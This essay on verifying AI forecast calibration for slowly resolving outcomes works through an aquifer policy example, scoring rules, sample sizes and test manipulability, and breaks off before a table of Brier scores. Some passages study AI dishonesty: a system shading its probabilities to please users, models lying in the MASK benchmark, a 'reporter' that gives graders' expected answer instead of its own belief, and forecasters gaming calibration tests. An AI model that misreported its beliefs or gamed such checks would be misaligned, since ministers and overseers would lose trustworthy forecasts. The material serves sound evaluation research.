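# Verifying AI calibration on long-horizon outcomes that resolve slowly

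## Calibration, scoring and the problem of late outcomes

Verifying the calibration of an AI system means checking whether the probabilities it gives match how often the events happen. Meteorologists have checked rain forecasts this way since at least 1950, and they can do so quickly because they know by the next day whether it rained. Other outcomes take much longer. For example, a government might ask an AI system whether to let farms pump more water from a deep aquifer, and the system might recommend the policy and put the chance of serious harm within 20 years at 10%. The minister needs evidence today that this probability is well calibrated, but the outcome may not be known for 20 years.

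A single outcome cannot show whether a forecaster is calibrated, even after a long wait. Suppose an AI gives a 10% chance that salt water will ruin an aquifer's wells. If the wells are ruined in year 12, the forecast may still have been right, since events with a 10% chance do happen. If the wells stay fresh, a rival forecaster who said 40% may also have been right. Calibration is a property of a set of forecasts. By the classic definition in Dawid's *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian*, a forecaster is well calibrated if, say, 30% of the events given a 30% chance happen in the long run.

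So the minister would want a large set of the system's old 20-year forecasts, all made at 10%, about a tenth of which had come true. Nobody has such a set, because no AI system of the kind now in use is 20 years old. The obstacle is the horizon, the time between making a forecast and the question resolving. A question resolves when its outcome becomes known and someone can score the forecast.

The minister also needs more than calibration. If one pumping scheme in ten ends badly, a system that gives every scheme a 10% chance of ending badly is perfectly calibrated, but it can't tell the minister which schemes are riskier. It lacks discrimination, the ability to give higher probabilities to events that happen than to events that don't. The usual score for probability forecasts combines calibration and discrimination, and a small example shows how to separate them.

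### Ten forecasts scored by hand

Suppose the same system forecast, for ten districts, whether the water table would fall below a set mark within a month. It gave a probability of 10% for five districts and 80% for the other five. A month later the level had fallen below the mark in three districts, all in the 80% group. The Brier score, where lower is better, is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it did not), averaged over the questions.

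| Stated probability | Outcome | Forecasts | Squared error of each | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | did not happen | 5 | 0.01 | 0.05 |
| 80% | happened | 3 | 0.04 | 0.12 |
| 80% | did not happen | 2 | 0.64 | 1.28 |
| All | | 10 | | 1.45 |

Dividing 1.45 by ten gives a Brier score of 0.145. Answering 50% to everything would have scored 0.25, so this looks respectable, but the single number hides what went right and what went wrong. Dimitriadis, Gneiting and Jordan (2020), in *Evaluating probabilistic classifiers*, set out how to split it:

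Brier score = miscalibration − discrimination + uncertainty

Miscalibration is the gap between the probability the system stated and how often the events happened. None of the events in the 10% group happened, so the gap is 0.1, which squares to 0.01. Three of the five events in the 80% group happened, or 60%, so the gap is 0.2, which squares to 0.04. Each group holds half the forecasts, so the average squared gap is 0.025.

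Discrimination depends on how far each group's frequency lies from the base rate, which is how often events of this kind happen (here 30%). The events happened 0% of the time in one group and 60% in the other. Both frequencies differ from the base rate by 0.3, so each squared difference is 0.09, and so is their average. The formula subtracts this term because greater discrimination improves the score.

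Uncertainty is the base rate times its complement, 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21. It depends only on the questions, so a forecaster cannot change it. The sum is 0.025 − 0.09 + 0.21 = 0.145, as before.

A forecaster who says 30% for all ten districts has zero miscalibration, because the event happened in three of them. The discrimination is also zero, because there is only one group and its frequency is the base rate. The score is therefore 0.21, all of it uncertainty. *Variance estimation for Brier Score decomposition* (2013) treats that figure as the benchmark that a useful forecast has to beat. The AI system beats it comfortably but is less well calibrated than this forecaster, so choosing between them on calibration alone would select the wrong one.

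The lazy forecaster had an advantage because he knew the base rate. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, worked an example with the same proportion, three rainy occasions out of ten, and pointed out that a forecaster does not know this figure beforehand and has to estimate it from climate records. Guessing 20% instead of 30% raises the score from 0.21 to 0.22. (Brier's own figures are twice these because he added the errors for "rain" and "no rain".) Rain has long records, but for the 20-year harms of a new kind of policy, there may be no record from which to estimate even a base rate.

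Real forecasts can also distinguish between outcomes while being poorly calibrated. Dimitriadis and colleagues scored day-ahead rain forecasts for Niamey, Niger, over 86 days in the summer of 2016. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts, whose system they describe as world-leading, scored 0.266, worse than the 0.244 for always stating the observed frequency of rain. Its forecasts did discriminate between wet and dry days (0.044), but their miscalibration (0.066) outweighed this. A purely statistical forecast did better on both counts and scored 0.206. The calibration results also depended on how the forecasts were grouped. Real probabilities rarely fall into two neat groups, so analysts sort them into bins, and for another of the Niamey forecasts, changing from ten bins to nine or eleven drastically altered how well calibrated it appeared.

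Miscalibration is the easier fault to repair once outcomes are known. Relabelling the AI system's 10% forecasts as 0% and its 80% forecasts as 60% improves its score on the ten districts from 0.145 to 0.12, without anyone learning anything new about groundwater. Five forecasts are far too few, though, to tell whether the 80% was miscalibrated or the system was unlucky. For 20-year forecasts, there are no outcomes yet to base the relabelling on, so calibration errors remain uncorrected.

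Brier had a further reason for his formula. Forecasters of his day were "hedging", as he put it, issuing forecasts that suited the scoring system instead of the ones they believed. He wanted a score that gave them no reason to. A formula with this property is a proper scoring rule: a forecaster expects the best score by stating their true probability. For the Brier score the algebra is short. A forecaster who believes p and states q expects a score of

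p(1 − p) + (q − p)²

which is smallest when q equals p. With a belief of 10%, stating 10% gives an expected score of 0.09, stating 0% gives 0.10, and stating 30% gives 0.13. Simply counting right and wrong calls gives no such incentive to be exact, because then it only matters on which side of 50% the forecast falls, and 10% and 45% earn the same mark.

All of this presupposes that somebody eventually computes the score. For a 20-year forecast made in 2026, that happens in 2046.

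### Honesty, calibration and knowledge

The minister could try to make sure the system is honest, which is worthwhile, but honesty is a different property from calibration. In *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) define honesty as saying what one believes to be true and truthfulness as saying what is true. Their formal definition concerns single answers, so an honest system that believes there is a 10% chance of harm answers "no harm". The obvious extension to probabilities is that an honest system reports its belief, 10%.

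A system that believes an event is 10% likely and reports 10% is honest, but it is badly calibrated if the events it considers 10% likely happen 30% of the time. If a tenth of aquifers fail, a system that honestly gives 10% for every aquifer is both honest and calibrated, but it cannot tell which aquifers are more likely to fail. A system's statements can also be calibrated but dishonest, if the probabilities it believes are twice as high as they should be and it halves them because users like low numbers.

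For the minister, the useful difference is how each property can be checked. Honesty can be checked without an outcome, at least in principle. In *The MASK Benchmark*, Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) first asked models about a fact in a setting that gave them a reason to lie, then asked about the same fact neutrally three times to establish what the model believed. A statement that contradicted the belief counted as a lie even if it was true. They measured accuracy, the match between belief and fact, separately. Across 27 models of the time, those trained with more computing power tended to be more accurate (a rank correlation of 0.87) and, if anything, less honest (−0.60).

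The method assumes that the neutral answer is the real belief. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) calls honesty "operationally undefined" when researchers have no insight into what a model takes to be true. *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?* (2026) uses "faithful calibration" for the match between how sure a model sounds and how sure it is. That term can mislead, because the match is honesty in the terms used here, and a model could be fully honest in this sense while being wrong about the world most of the time.

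In practice, there is a large gap between being well calibrated and knowing which answers are right, even on questions whose answers anyone can look up. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (Yona, Geva and Matias, 2026) reviewed studies of how well language models' confidence separates their right answers from their wrong ones. The usual measure is the chance that a model has more confidence in a randomly chosen right answer than in a randomly chosen wrong one, where 50% is guessing. Most results were between 70% and 85%. In a simulation near the bottom of that range, a well-calibrated model that erred on 25% of questions had to withhold 52% of its correct answers to reduce its error rate to 5%. These were factual questions, and forecasts may differ, but it would be surprising if models were better at separating right forecasts from wrong ones.

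Friedl and colleagues also prove a theorem about developers who can grade every training answer correctly but would make mistakes on some questions outside the training set. In that case, a system that reports its beliefs and a system that predicts what the graders will conclude earn the same marks throughout training, so a training method that is indifferent between equally capable systems may produce the second one. The theorem does not establish how often this happens. But nobody can grade 20-year questions during training, and the minister could not tell from good marks on month-ahead questions which of the two systems is advising him.

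### Late outcomes, missing outcomes and effects

Some forecasts can be fully scored only after decades. Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, in *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*, scored forecasts from 1988 and 1997 that became fully resolvable only in 2022, and some of the 1997 questions about nuclear war run until 2097. In *ForecastBench*, Karger, Chen and colleagues (2024) collect AI forecasts of statistical series at eight horizons, from seven days to ten years, so a ten-year forecast entered in 2024 resolves in 2034. For questions taken from prediction markets, they score unresolved forecasts against the current crowd forecast, reasoning that crowds tend toward the truth as the resolution date approaches. This is sensible for a question with a month to run, but for one with 20 years to run, the score mostly measures agreement with the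 crowd.

Until the deadline passes, the set of resolved forecasts is also biased towards yes. A forecast of "serious harm within 20 years" can resolve as yes in any year, but as no only at the end. If 100 such forecasts each give a 10% chance and are perfectly calibrated, two or three of the harms will probably have occurred after five years, and no question will have resolved as no. Scoring only the resolved questions would then make it look as if the 10% forecasts came true every time.

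To check the first year's risk instead, the minister would need many similar policies. Tetlock and colleagues give the compounding formula that actuaries use: if the chance of an event in each period is f, the chance of at least one event over T periods is 1 − (1 − f)^T. By this formula, a 10% risk over 20 years is about 0.5% a year, or one harm a year among some 190 similar policies. The formula also assumes that the risk is the same every year, which is a poor assumption for an aquifer that turns salty slowly.

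Late outcomes also deprive forecasters of feedback. Kadane and Lichtenstein (1982), in *A Subjectivist View of Calibration*, showed that a forecaster whose probabilities obey the laws of probability always expects to be calibrated if they learn each outcome before making the next forecast. Without that feedback, a forecaster who treats a set of events as interchangeable expects to be calibrated only if they also regard the events as independent. Long-range forecasts made in one sitting get no feedback, and the events they cover often share causes. Suppose there is a 10% chance of a long drought, and ten aquifers will all fail if it comes and all survive if it doesn't. The right forecast of failure for each aquifer is 10%, but the share that fails will be either 0% or 100%.

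Other forecasts can never be scored, sometimes because the question is ambiguous. Tetlock and colleagues describe a "clairvoyance test", which a question passes if someone who could see the future could answer it without asking what it means. They concede that some of their own wording failed, since people could dispute what counts as a formally declared nuclear power. "Serious harm" is far more open to dispute. A conditional forecast also can't be scored if its condition is never met. If the system had put the risk at 40% and the government had dropped the plan, nobody would ever learn what the pumping would have done. A record built from real advice therefore over-represents the plans that the system favoured.

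The minister is asking about the effect of the policy, which is the difference between what happens to the wells with the extra pumping and what would have happened to the same wells over the same years without it. "Will the wells turn salty within 20 years if farms pump more?" asks only about an event. Suppose the risk of that event is 10% with the extra pumping. If the risk without it is 8%, because the sea is rising anyway, the policy adds two percentage points. If the risk without it is 1%, the policy adds nine. The 10% forecast would be equally correct in both cases, with the same expected Brier score, but the sensible decision could well be different.

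Effects are harder to score than events because we can observe only one of the two outcomes being compared. Suppose the system gives each of 100 aquifers where farms pump more a 10% chance of failing, and claims the chance would have been 1% without the extra pumping. The true figure without it is 8%. If ten of the 100 fail, the system's forecasts of events are perfectly calibrated, but its estimate of the effect is more than four times too large, and the 100 outcomes can't reveal the mistake. Comparing them with aquifers without extra pumping would help only if the two groups were otherwise alike, and governments presumably choose to pump where it looks safest. Randomising the choice would fix that and reveal the average effect, which is why researchers can score forecasts of trial results. Even a trial would not show which of the failed aquifers would have failed without the extra pumping,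 and few governments will assign pumping at random and wait 20 years for the results.

Evaluators can use argument to judge what would have happened if events had gone differently, but the score then depends on who judges. Tetlock and colleagues rescored their forecasts under alternative histories. The experts' advantage over generalists grew if Iran was assumed to have acquired a nuclear weapon before 2022, and disappeared if a nuclear war was assumed to have occurred.

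Calibration can be checked today only over horizons short enough for an adequate number of forecasts to have resolved. It is an open question whether calibration over those horizons transfers to forecasts of 10% on questions that resolve in 20 years.

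## What a short-term track record can prove in theory

The simplest way to get from a one-year record to a 20-year forecast is the compounding formula given earlier. If an event has the same chance f every year, (1 − f)^T is the chance of escaping it for T years in a row, and the remainder is the chance that it happens at least once:

1 − (1 − f)^T

A risk of 1% a year becomes 22% over 25 years, because 0.99 to the 25th power is about 0.78. A risk of 2% a year becomes 40%. People tend to underestimate how quickly risk adds up, but the arithmetic is easy to check. The weak point is f, the estimate of annual risk. A minister would treat a 22% chance of ruined wells very differently from a 40% chance, yet the short-run difference between them is only about one event per hundred one-year questions.

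### How many one-year questions it takes

Suppose an AI system gives a 1% chance to each of 1,000 independent one-year questions. If 1% is right, about ten of the events should happen, with a standard deviation of √(1,000 × 0.01 × 0.99), or 3.1. By the usual 5% standard of significance, an evaluator rejects the forecasts if the count is more than 1.96 standard deviations from ten, which on the high side means 17 events or more. If the true risk is 2%, the expected count is 20, and the chance of reaching 17 is just under 80%. The textbook formula for the number of questions gives nearly the same answer:

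n = [1.96 × √(0.01 × 0.99) + 0.84 × √(0.02 × 0.98)]² / (0.02 − 0.01)² ≈ 980

Here 1.96 sets the significance level at 5%, and 0.84 sets the power, the chance of catching a real difference, at 80%.

An evaluator who already had 25-year outcomes would need only about 50 to tell 22% from 40%. But 50 aquifers over 25 years make 1,250 aquifer-years, which is about as much observation as the short questions require. Short questions can therefore supply the evidence if there are enough of them. An AI system can answer 1,000 questions in an afternoon, but it is hard to find 1,000 independent events to ask about.

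Each short question carries very little information. If the true annual risk is 2%, a forecast of 1% adds (0.02 − 0.01)², or 0.0001, to an expected Brier score of about 0.02. The same error compounded over 25 years adds 0.03 to the expected score of a 25-year forecast. Two systems that differed in this way would look tied on a benchmark of short questions.

The minister's 10% over 20 years corresponds to about 0.5% a year. Distinguishing that from 1% a year, which compounds to 18% over the same period, takes about 2,000 questions. Even if the system gives a probability of 0.5% on each of 1,000 independent questions and exactly five of the events happen, as predicted, the 95% confidence interval for the yearly risk is wide. It runs from about 0.16% to 1.16%, which compounds to between 3% and 21% over 20 years.

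### Correlated outcomes

These figures all assume that the outcomes are independent. When they share causes, the evaluator has less evidence than the number of questions suggests. If n outcomes each have variance v, and every pair has correlation r, their average has variance v(1 + (n − 1)r)/n. For independent outcomes it would be v/n. A correlated set is therefore worth only as much as an independent set of this size:

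n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

With a correlation of r = 0.1, 200 long-range questions provide about as much information as ten independent ones (200/20.9). Adding questions hardly helps, because this figure can never exceed 1/r, which is ten here.

A correlation of 0.1 may well be realistic. For events with a 10% chance, it means that learning of one failed aquifer raises the chance for any other from 10% to 19%, which a shared drought could easily do. If the 200 outcomes were independent, the observed frequency would have a standard error of about two percentage points. With this correlation, the standard error is nearly ten points, so a system whose 10% forecasts came true 20% of the time might simply have been unlucky. Waiting until 2046 would not settle whether the system was miscalibrated or unlucky if all 200 questions were about aquifers in the same dry region.

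Short questions suffer from this too. For events with a 1% chance, a correlation of just 0.01 means that one event raises the chance of another from 1% to 2%, and it cuts 1,000 questions to the equivalent of 91. The remedy is to draw the questions from many different years and unrelated subjects. Long-range forecasts offer less room for this, since 20-year forecasts from the same year all run through the same two decades. (The formula treats every pair of questions alike. Real questions come in clusters, so the true loss could be smaller or larger.)

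### What transfer assumes

Suppose the evaluator has solved these problems and knows the system's one-year calibration exactly. Let c₁(q) be the share of events that happen when the system gives them probability q one year ahead, and let c₂₀(q) be the same share for forecasts 20 years ahead. Transfer is the assumption that c₂₀ and c₁ are the same function, meaning that errors at long horizons are distributed like errors at short ones. A larger one-year record makes the estimate of c₁ more precise but doesn't test this assumption.

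Compounding avoids comparing the two functions, but it is correct only for what Tetlock and colleagues call a stationary series, one whose yearly risk does not drift. One can easily construct a forecaster that breaks this condition and keeps a perfect one-year record.

Suppose salt water is moving towards a group of similar wells and will get close to them in about ten years. Until then, each well has a 0.5% chance a year of turning salty. After that, the chance rises to 5% a year. The forecaster looks at recent measurements, which are a good guide to the coming year but don't help predict the coming decade.

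| | Years 1–10 | Years 11–20 | All 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| True risk | 0.5% a year | 5% a year | 43% |
| One-year forecasts, renewed each year | 0.5% | 5% | |
| 20-year forecast at the start | | | 10% |

The forecaster compounds a 0.5% annual risk over 20 years and gets 10%. The true 20-year risk is 1 − 0.995^10 × 0.95^10, or 43%, because the annual risk rises to 5% in year 11. The measurements change that year and the one-year forecasts also rise to 5%, so they stay calibrated. An evaluator who scored only one-year forecasts could watch for the full 20 years without finding a fault.

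Compounding can also go wrong when each aquifer's risk stays constant. Suppose a tenth of aquifers have a 10% chance of failing each year, and the rest cannot fail. A forecaster who can't tell them apart gives every aquifer 1%, which is perfectly calibrated in the first year. Compounding that 1% over 25 years gives a 22% chance of failure, but only 9% of the aquifers are expected to fail, because most of the weak ones fail early and the sound ones never do. The error comes from the forecaster's lack of discrimination, which an evaluator who checks only short-term calibration would miss.

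The laws of probability alone require only that an event's chance of happening within 20 years be at least as large as its chance of happening within one. A correct one-year probability of 0.5% is therefore compatible with any 20-year probability from 0.5% to 100%.

Additional assumptions can justify inferring long-range calibration from a short-term record. Compounding yearly risks is valid if the yearly risk is constant or changes in a known way, and if the forecaster can separate high-risk cases from low-risk ones. Alternatively, the evaluator could measure the system's errors at one, two and five years and assume that the trend continues to 20. Knowing that the system uses the same method for long-range and short-range forecasts would also help, though in the salt water example the method was the same and the forecast was still wrong.

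Weaker assumptions give weaker conclusions, but these may still be useful. If a hydrologist can argue that the yearly risk will stay between half and three times its present 0.5%, the 20-year risk must be between 5% and 26%, and a minister might be able to decide based on that range. But the hydrologist's argument depends on knowledge of the aquifer, which no forecasting record can replace.

The assumptions that make a short record most conclusive also leave a minister with the least need for an AI system. Olszewski and Sandroni (2008), in *Manipulability of Future-Independent Tests*, remark that a tester who knew the outcomes were independent and had a constant probability could work out that probability from the data, without the forecaster's help. Similarly, a minister who knew that the risk was constant and equal for all aquifers could estimate it from public records.

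### Calibration without knowledge

Work in statistics and game theory shows that a system can have a good one-year record without knowing anything about even one-year risks.

Dawid proved that a forecaster who obeys the laws of probability and gets daily feedback must be certain, and not just expect, that they will be calibrated in the long run. By the forecaster's own beliefs, the expected difference between outcome and forecast is zero each day, whatever has happened before. The differences therefore don't tend to build up in one direction, and their average shrinks to zero. The same holds for any subset of days, as long as nobody uses a day's outcome to decide whether to include it.

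A forecaster's certainty of being well calibrated doesn't guarantee that the forecasts will be. Joseph Kadane, in a comment printed with Dawid's article, imagined someone who is sure that it will rain on every odd-numbered day and stay dry on every even-numbered one. This person obeys the laws of probability, but his forecasts will soon be wrong. Oakes (1985) showed that for every forecaster who obeys those laws, there is a possible world in which the forecasts are miscalibrated. In that world, the true chance of rain each day depends on the forecast in such a way that the two never match. Dawid thought his own theorem counted against the theory that rational belief is just obedience to the laws of probability, because forecasters who obey them must rule out their own miscalibration however strong the evidence for it.

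A forecaster can also pass a calibration test while knowing nothing about the weather. In one of Dawid's examples, a forecaster who has seen r rainy days out of n gives a probability of (r + 1)/(n + 2) for rain on the next day, roughly the frequency so far. If the frequency of rain stabilizes, this forecaster is calibrated in the long run. Dawid's remedy is to check calibration on subsets of days, such as those that follow a rainy day. If rain comes in spells, it will be more frequent on those days than the forecasts imply.

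Unfortunately, a cleverer forecaster can defeat this kind of remedy. Olszewski and Sandroni give a simple case in which the tester compares the average forecast with the frequency of the event. The forecaster keeps a running total of forecasts minus outcomes. If the total is negative, the next forecast is 100%. If it is positive, the next forecast is 0%, and if it is zero, 50%. Here is how this works over five months with arbitrary outcomes:

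| Month | Total before | Forecast | Event happened? | Total after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 50% | No | +0.5 |
| 2 | +0.5 | 0% | Yes | −0.5 |
| 3 | −0.5 | 100% | Yes | −0.5 |
| 4 | −0.5 | 100% | No | +0.5 |
| 5 | +0.5 | 0% | Yes | −0.5 |

The total stays between −0.5 and +0.5 whatever the outcomes, so after 100 months the average forecast is within half a percentage point of the observed frequency.

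Better tests would show that these forecasts are very bad. Their Brier score is 0.65, whereas answering 50% every month would have scored 0.25. They would also fail a proper calibration test, which checks each stated probability separately, because the event happened both times the forecaster said 0%. But Foster and Vohra (1998), in *Asymptotic Calibration*, proved that even an ignorant forecaster can pass the proper test on any sequence of outcomes, provided the forecaster may choose forecasts partly at random. The randomness is essential because, for any predictable forecaster, there is a sequence in which it rains whenever the forecast is below 50% and stays dry otherwise.

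The Brier score is less help against this forecaster. The forecaster's miscalibration is close to zero, so by the decomposition its score can be only slightly worse than that of someone who always states the true base rate. It may still lack discrimination. Evaluators should therefore give little weight to a good calibration record unless the same forecasts also discriminate well on questions where a simple rule would not.

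It is hard to design a test that an ignorant forecaster cannot pass. *The reproducible properties of correct forecasts* (Sandroni, 2003) showed that if an expert who knows the real probabilities will almost certainly pass a test, an ignorant forecaster who knows the test can also pass it, whatever the outcomes are.

The proof treats testing as a game between the forecaster and nature. A forecaster who knew the probabilities nature was using could pass the test by stating them. By the minimax theorem of game theory, under certain conditions, a player who may randomise does as well choosing before seeing the opponent's strategy as choosing after. So the forecaster must have a single random strategy that does almost as well whatever probabilities nature uses.

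Other results removed most of the remaining exceptions. Lehrer had already shown, in *Any Inspection is Manipulable* (2001), that a forecaster can pass even infinitely many calibration tests at once, so checking many subsets doesn't prevent manipulation. Olszewski and Sandroni extended the result to all tests that reject a forecaster using only the outcomes so far and the forecasts made along the way. Shmaya's *Many inspections are manipulable* (2008) extended it further to tests that may need an infinite record to produce a result, except for some that are too exotic to use in practice.

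These theorems describe a forecaster who tries to pass the test, and they are not evidence that any AI system does this. But a developer can take the first step towards it without intending to game the test, by relabelling a system's probabilities to match past frequencies, as in the ten-district example.

### Tests that are harder to fool

The strategies for gaming calibration tests rely on feedback from past outcomes. The forecaster in the five-month example had to learn each month's outcome before choosing the next forecast, and Foster and Vohra's strategy also needs feedback. A system that issues 500 different 20-year forecasts in one sitting gets no feedback between them. Dawid's theorem about honest forecasters likewise does not cover someone who issues the whole coming year's forecasts on 31 December and then retires. The lack of feedback makes it harder to game the test, but also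 harder for an honest forecaster to correct mistakes. A system that made one 20-year forecast at a time and waited for each outcome would need 2,000 years to learn from 100 of them.

A bluffer can still pass some tests when forecasts are sealed. *Testable forecasts* (Pomatto, 2021) describes a test in which the forecaster must state the whole forecast in advance, and passes if the actual outcomes were more probable under the forecast than under a benchmark. Suppose there are ten yes-or-no questions and the benchmark treats each as a coin toss, giving each of the 1,024 possible sequences a probability of 1/1,024. The bluffer picks one sequence at random, declares it impossible, and gives each of the others a probability of 1/1,023. The bluffer then passes unless the excluded sequence occurs, so the chance of passing is 99.9%.

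The margin of victory is tiny, but if a tester demanded a larger one, a true expert would fail if the events really were coin tosses. The trick also requires a probability for every combination of outcomes, so a system that states only ten separate probabilities can't use it in this form.

The example illustrates a general result. *Strategic Manipulation of Empirical Tests* (Olszewski and Sandroni, 2008) considers an ignorant forecaster who must announce a complete theory before any data arrive. For any test that true experts are likely to pass, and any number of periods fixed in advance, the forecaster can choose a theory at random that will probably survive that long. *A nonmanipulable test* (Olszewski and Sandroni, 2009) constructs a test that, given unlimited data, no ignorant strategy is sure to pass. But the minister has too little data, and sealed 20-year forecasts made in 2026 cannot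 help him before 2046.

A more practical solution is to compare two forecasters. *Testing Multiple Forecasters* (Feinberg and Stewart, 2008) proposes a test called cross-calibration. For example, the tester collects the times when one forecaster said 40% and the other said 30%, and counts how often the event happened. The observed frequency cannot match both forecasts, so if the disagreement keeps recurring, at least one forecaster fails. A true expert always passes in the long run. An ignorant rival fails unless the true probabilities belong to a set that is small in a technical sense.

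*Comparative Testing of Experts* (Al-Najjar and Weinstein, 2008) uses a simpler method that favours whichever forecaster gave the higher probability to what happened. Feinberg and Stewart point out that there is a fixed limit on how long this method takes to tell an expert from a rival whose forecasts are far from the truth.

Both methods work best when one of the forecasters is a true expert. The simpler method cannot expose bluffing when both forecasters are bluffers. A stricter version of cross-calibration sometimes can, but it also fails some true experts, and it works only if the bluffers cannot coordinate their random choices. Two AI systems trained on much the same text might make the same mistakes without any coordination, so comparing them would reveal little.

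Another option is to accept that some true experts will fail. The tester can decide in advance which kinds of process are plausible and reject any forecast that doesn't fit. Pomatto worked out when this helps. An observer could spread probability over all the plausible processes and forecast by averaging them. If some way of spreading it produces forecasts that differ enough from those of every single plausible process, then requiring the forecaster to beat that observer is a good test. Stewart reached a related result for testers who have prior beliefs about the process and will tolerate a small chance of failing a true expert.

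*Testing Theories with Learnable and Predictive Representations* (Al-Najjar, Sandroni and colleagues, 2010) limits the forecaster to theories that observers could learn from data, as they can with standard statistical models. The forecaster must name a date by which he will have learned enough to make a sharp prediction about future frequencies, and the tester checks that prediction. This seems a sensible requirement for a 20-year question. A system said to understand salt intrusion should be able to give a date by which measurements will show whether it is right.

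Some restrictions are too weak. Olszewski and Sandroni show that it doesn't help to assume only that the order of the outcomes carries no information, which is about the mildest way of saying that the questions are alike. So the tester needs a substantive view of how the process behaves over time, just as for transfer. A minister who wants either guarantee needs some knowledge of aquifers.

Limits on computing power also offer some protection. In *The Complexity of Forecast Testing*, Fortnow and Vohra (2009) describe a test that is quick to run, and a process to go with it, for which any ignorant forecaster able to fool the test could also solve problems that computer scientists believe are very hard. These limits don't protect ordinary comparisons of averages with frequencies, because the five-month bluff takes only one subtraction a month.

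### Two reporters with the same record

In all these cases the bluffer doesn't know the answer, but a system might also know it and not give it. The Alignment Research Center, a non-profit research group, described this problem in 2021 and called it "eliciting latent knowledge". Its main example is an AI system that guards a diamond in a vault while people watch through cameras. The developers train a "reporter", a component that answers questions about what the system knows, by rewarding answers they judge to be correct.

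A reporter could earn the reward either by stating what the system believes about the diamond or by predicting what a person watching the cameras would conclude. Both methods give the same answer unless that person would be wrong. This could happen if a thief has put a picture of the diamond in front of the camera, which is when the owner most needs the truth.

Forecasts divide in the same way, but by horizon instead of by camera. Suppose the system believes there is an 80% chance that the water table will fall below a set mark this month, and a 30% chance that salt will ruin the wells within 20 years. During training, the developers can grade the monthly forecast by its outcome but not the 20-year one, so for that they ask a panel of hydrologists, who would put the chance at 10%.

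| Question | System's belief | Source of the grade | Reporter that states beliefs | Reporter that states what graders accept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Water table below the mark this month | 80% | The outcome | 80% | 80% |
| Salt ruins the wells within 20 years | 30% | A panel that expects 10% | 30% | 10% |

On the monthly question, the outcome decides what the graders accept, so a proper scoring rule rewards both reporters for saying 80%. Their Brier scores, calibration and discrimination on resolved questions are identical. If the panel's grades count in training, the reporter that says 10% gets a higher score. If the developers leave the 20-year questions ungraded, the scores favour neither reporter, and the system's answers depend on which habit it learned elsewhere. Scoring 20-year questions against the current crowd forecast, as ForecastBench does with unresolved market questions, would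 only replace the panel with the crowd.

This failure needs a different remedy from the one in the saltwater example. That forecaster did not know the risk would rise, so more hydrology would have improved the forecast. In this case, the system already has a better estimate than the one it gives, and more knowledge would only widen the gap between its belief and its answer.

So far, researchers have mostly tried to make training favour the reporter that states beliefs. The Alignment Research Center considered penalising reporters that use a lot of computation, in the hope that imitating a human judge takes more computation than reading off a belief. It also gave a counterexample, in which a system is so large and strange that translating its beliefs into human terms takes more computation than imitating the judge.

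The theorem of Friedl and colleagues does not rule this out, because it covers only training methods that do not favor one equally capable system over another. But its other condition, that the developers would misjudge some questions outside the training set, almost certainly holds for 20-year forecasts.

Comparing the two reporters by the methods of Feinberg and Stewart or Al-Najjar and Weinstein would not help either, since they give the same forecast on every resolved question. If the minister had access to both, he would see that one said 30% and the other 10%, and he would know that he could not rely on both. But he could not tell from their records which to believe.

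## Human forecasts scored up to 25 years later

Nobody can score an AI system's 25-year forecasts yet, but some human forecasts from decades ago have resolved. If forecasters who were calibrated at short horizons stayed calibrated at 25 years, that would be evidence that calibration can transfer from short horizons to long ones, at least for human judgement.

In *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* (2019), Luke Muehlhauser looked for studies that had checked large collections of forecasts made at least ten years ahead. He wrote the review for Open Philanthropy, a foundation that makes long-range forecasts about its own grants. He found the existing studies disappointing and commissioned a new one, but concluded that it was difficult to learn much of value from any of them.

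### Old forecasts that nobody can score

Many old forecasts are too vague to score. In 1964, someone predicted that "reliable weather forecasts" would be in use between 1972 and 1988, without saying how accurate they had to be to count as reliable. Other forecasts are precise, but the reliable data needed to check them are missing. A forecast from 1967 said that the United States would have about 232 million people aged 14 and over by 2000. The commissioned study found two sources for the true figure, but they disagreed substantially, and one counted only people aged 15 and over.

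The lack of probabilities is the biggest obstacle to measuring calibration. Most forecasters either didn't say how confident they were or used words like "possibly" and "likely", which mean very different things to different readers. Without probabilities, nobody can tell whether a forecaster who was right half the time was well calibrated or badly overconfident.

The forecasts also usually had no baseline for comparison. A forecaster can build an excellent record from easy predictions, such as that the world's population will still be above five billion in ten years. To see whether a record reflects skill, an evaluator needs to know how a simple rule, or a poll of educated people at the time, would have done on the same questions. Few of the forecasters had much reason to try hard, since as far as Muehlhauser could tell, the people behind even the best-known exercises never checked the forecasts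 afterward.

Anyone recording an AI system's 20-year forecasts today can avoid most of these problems by fixing the wording, the probabilities and the baseline in advance. "Serious harm" is harder to define, but the minister could name a panel to rule on it in 2046. The system would then have to forecast the panel's ruling as well as the state of the wells, and allow for the chance that no panel member is available.

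The best-designed forecasting studies mostly had short horizons. In the Good Judgment Project, a large forecasting tournament of the 2010s, most forecasts looked one to six months ahead. About 375 days before a question closed, ordinary participants did no better than chance at putting their forecasts on the correct side of 50%. The "superforecasters", a group selected for their accuracy, did much better than chance, and were roughly as good at 375 days as at 125. This result is encouraging, but it only covers discrimination over about a year.

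### Nuclear weapons and borders

The longest record with proper probabilities comes from the study by Tetlock and colleagues, which began as a side exercise in a larger project on political forecasting. Thirteen people in 1988 gave separate probabilities that each of 21 candidates, nearly all countries, would declare itself a nuclear power and back this up with a verified test within 5, 10 and 25 years. Another exercise in 1997 had 34 people do the same for a slightly different list of 21, and also answer 40 questions about whether a country's borders would change through secession, force or negotiation.

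The researchers classed people as experts if they had worked professionally on the topic (in 1988) or written about it (in 1997). This gave 15 experts on nuclear proliferation and nine on borders. The others were well-educated generalists.

To give forecasters a fair chance, the researchers chose topics that change slowly, since nobody can name the president of the United States 25 years ahead. They also left out countries where change was hardly conceivable, since anyone could see, for example, that Iceland was unlikely to build a nuclear bomb.

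India and Pakistan tested weapons in 1998, and North Korea followed in 2006. Pakistan and North Korea were on both lists, so five of the 42 nuclear questions resolved as yes within 25 years, a base rate of 12%. Nine of the 40 border questions did, or 23%. These are the Brier scores:

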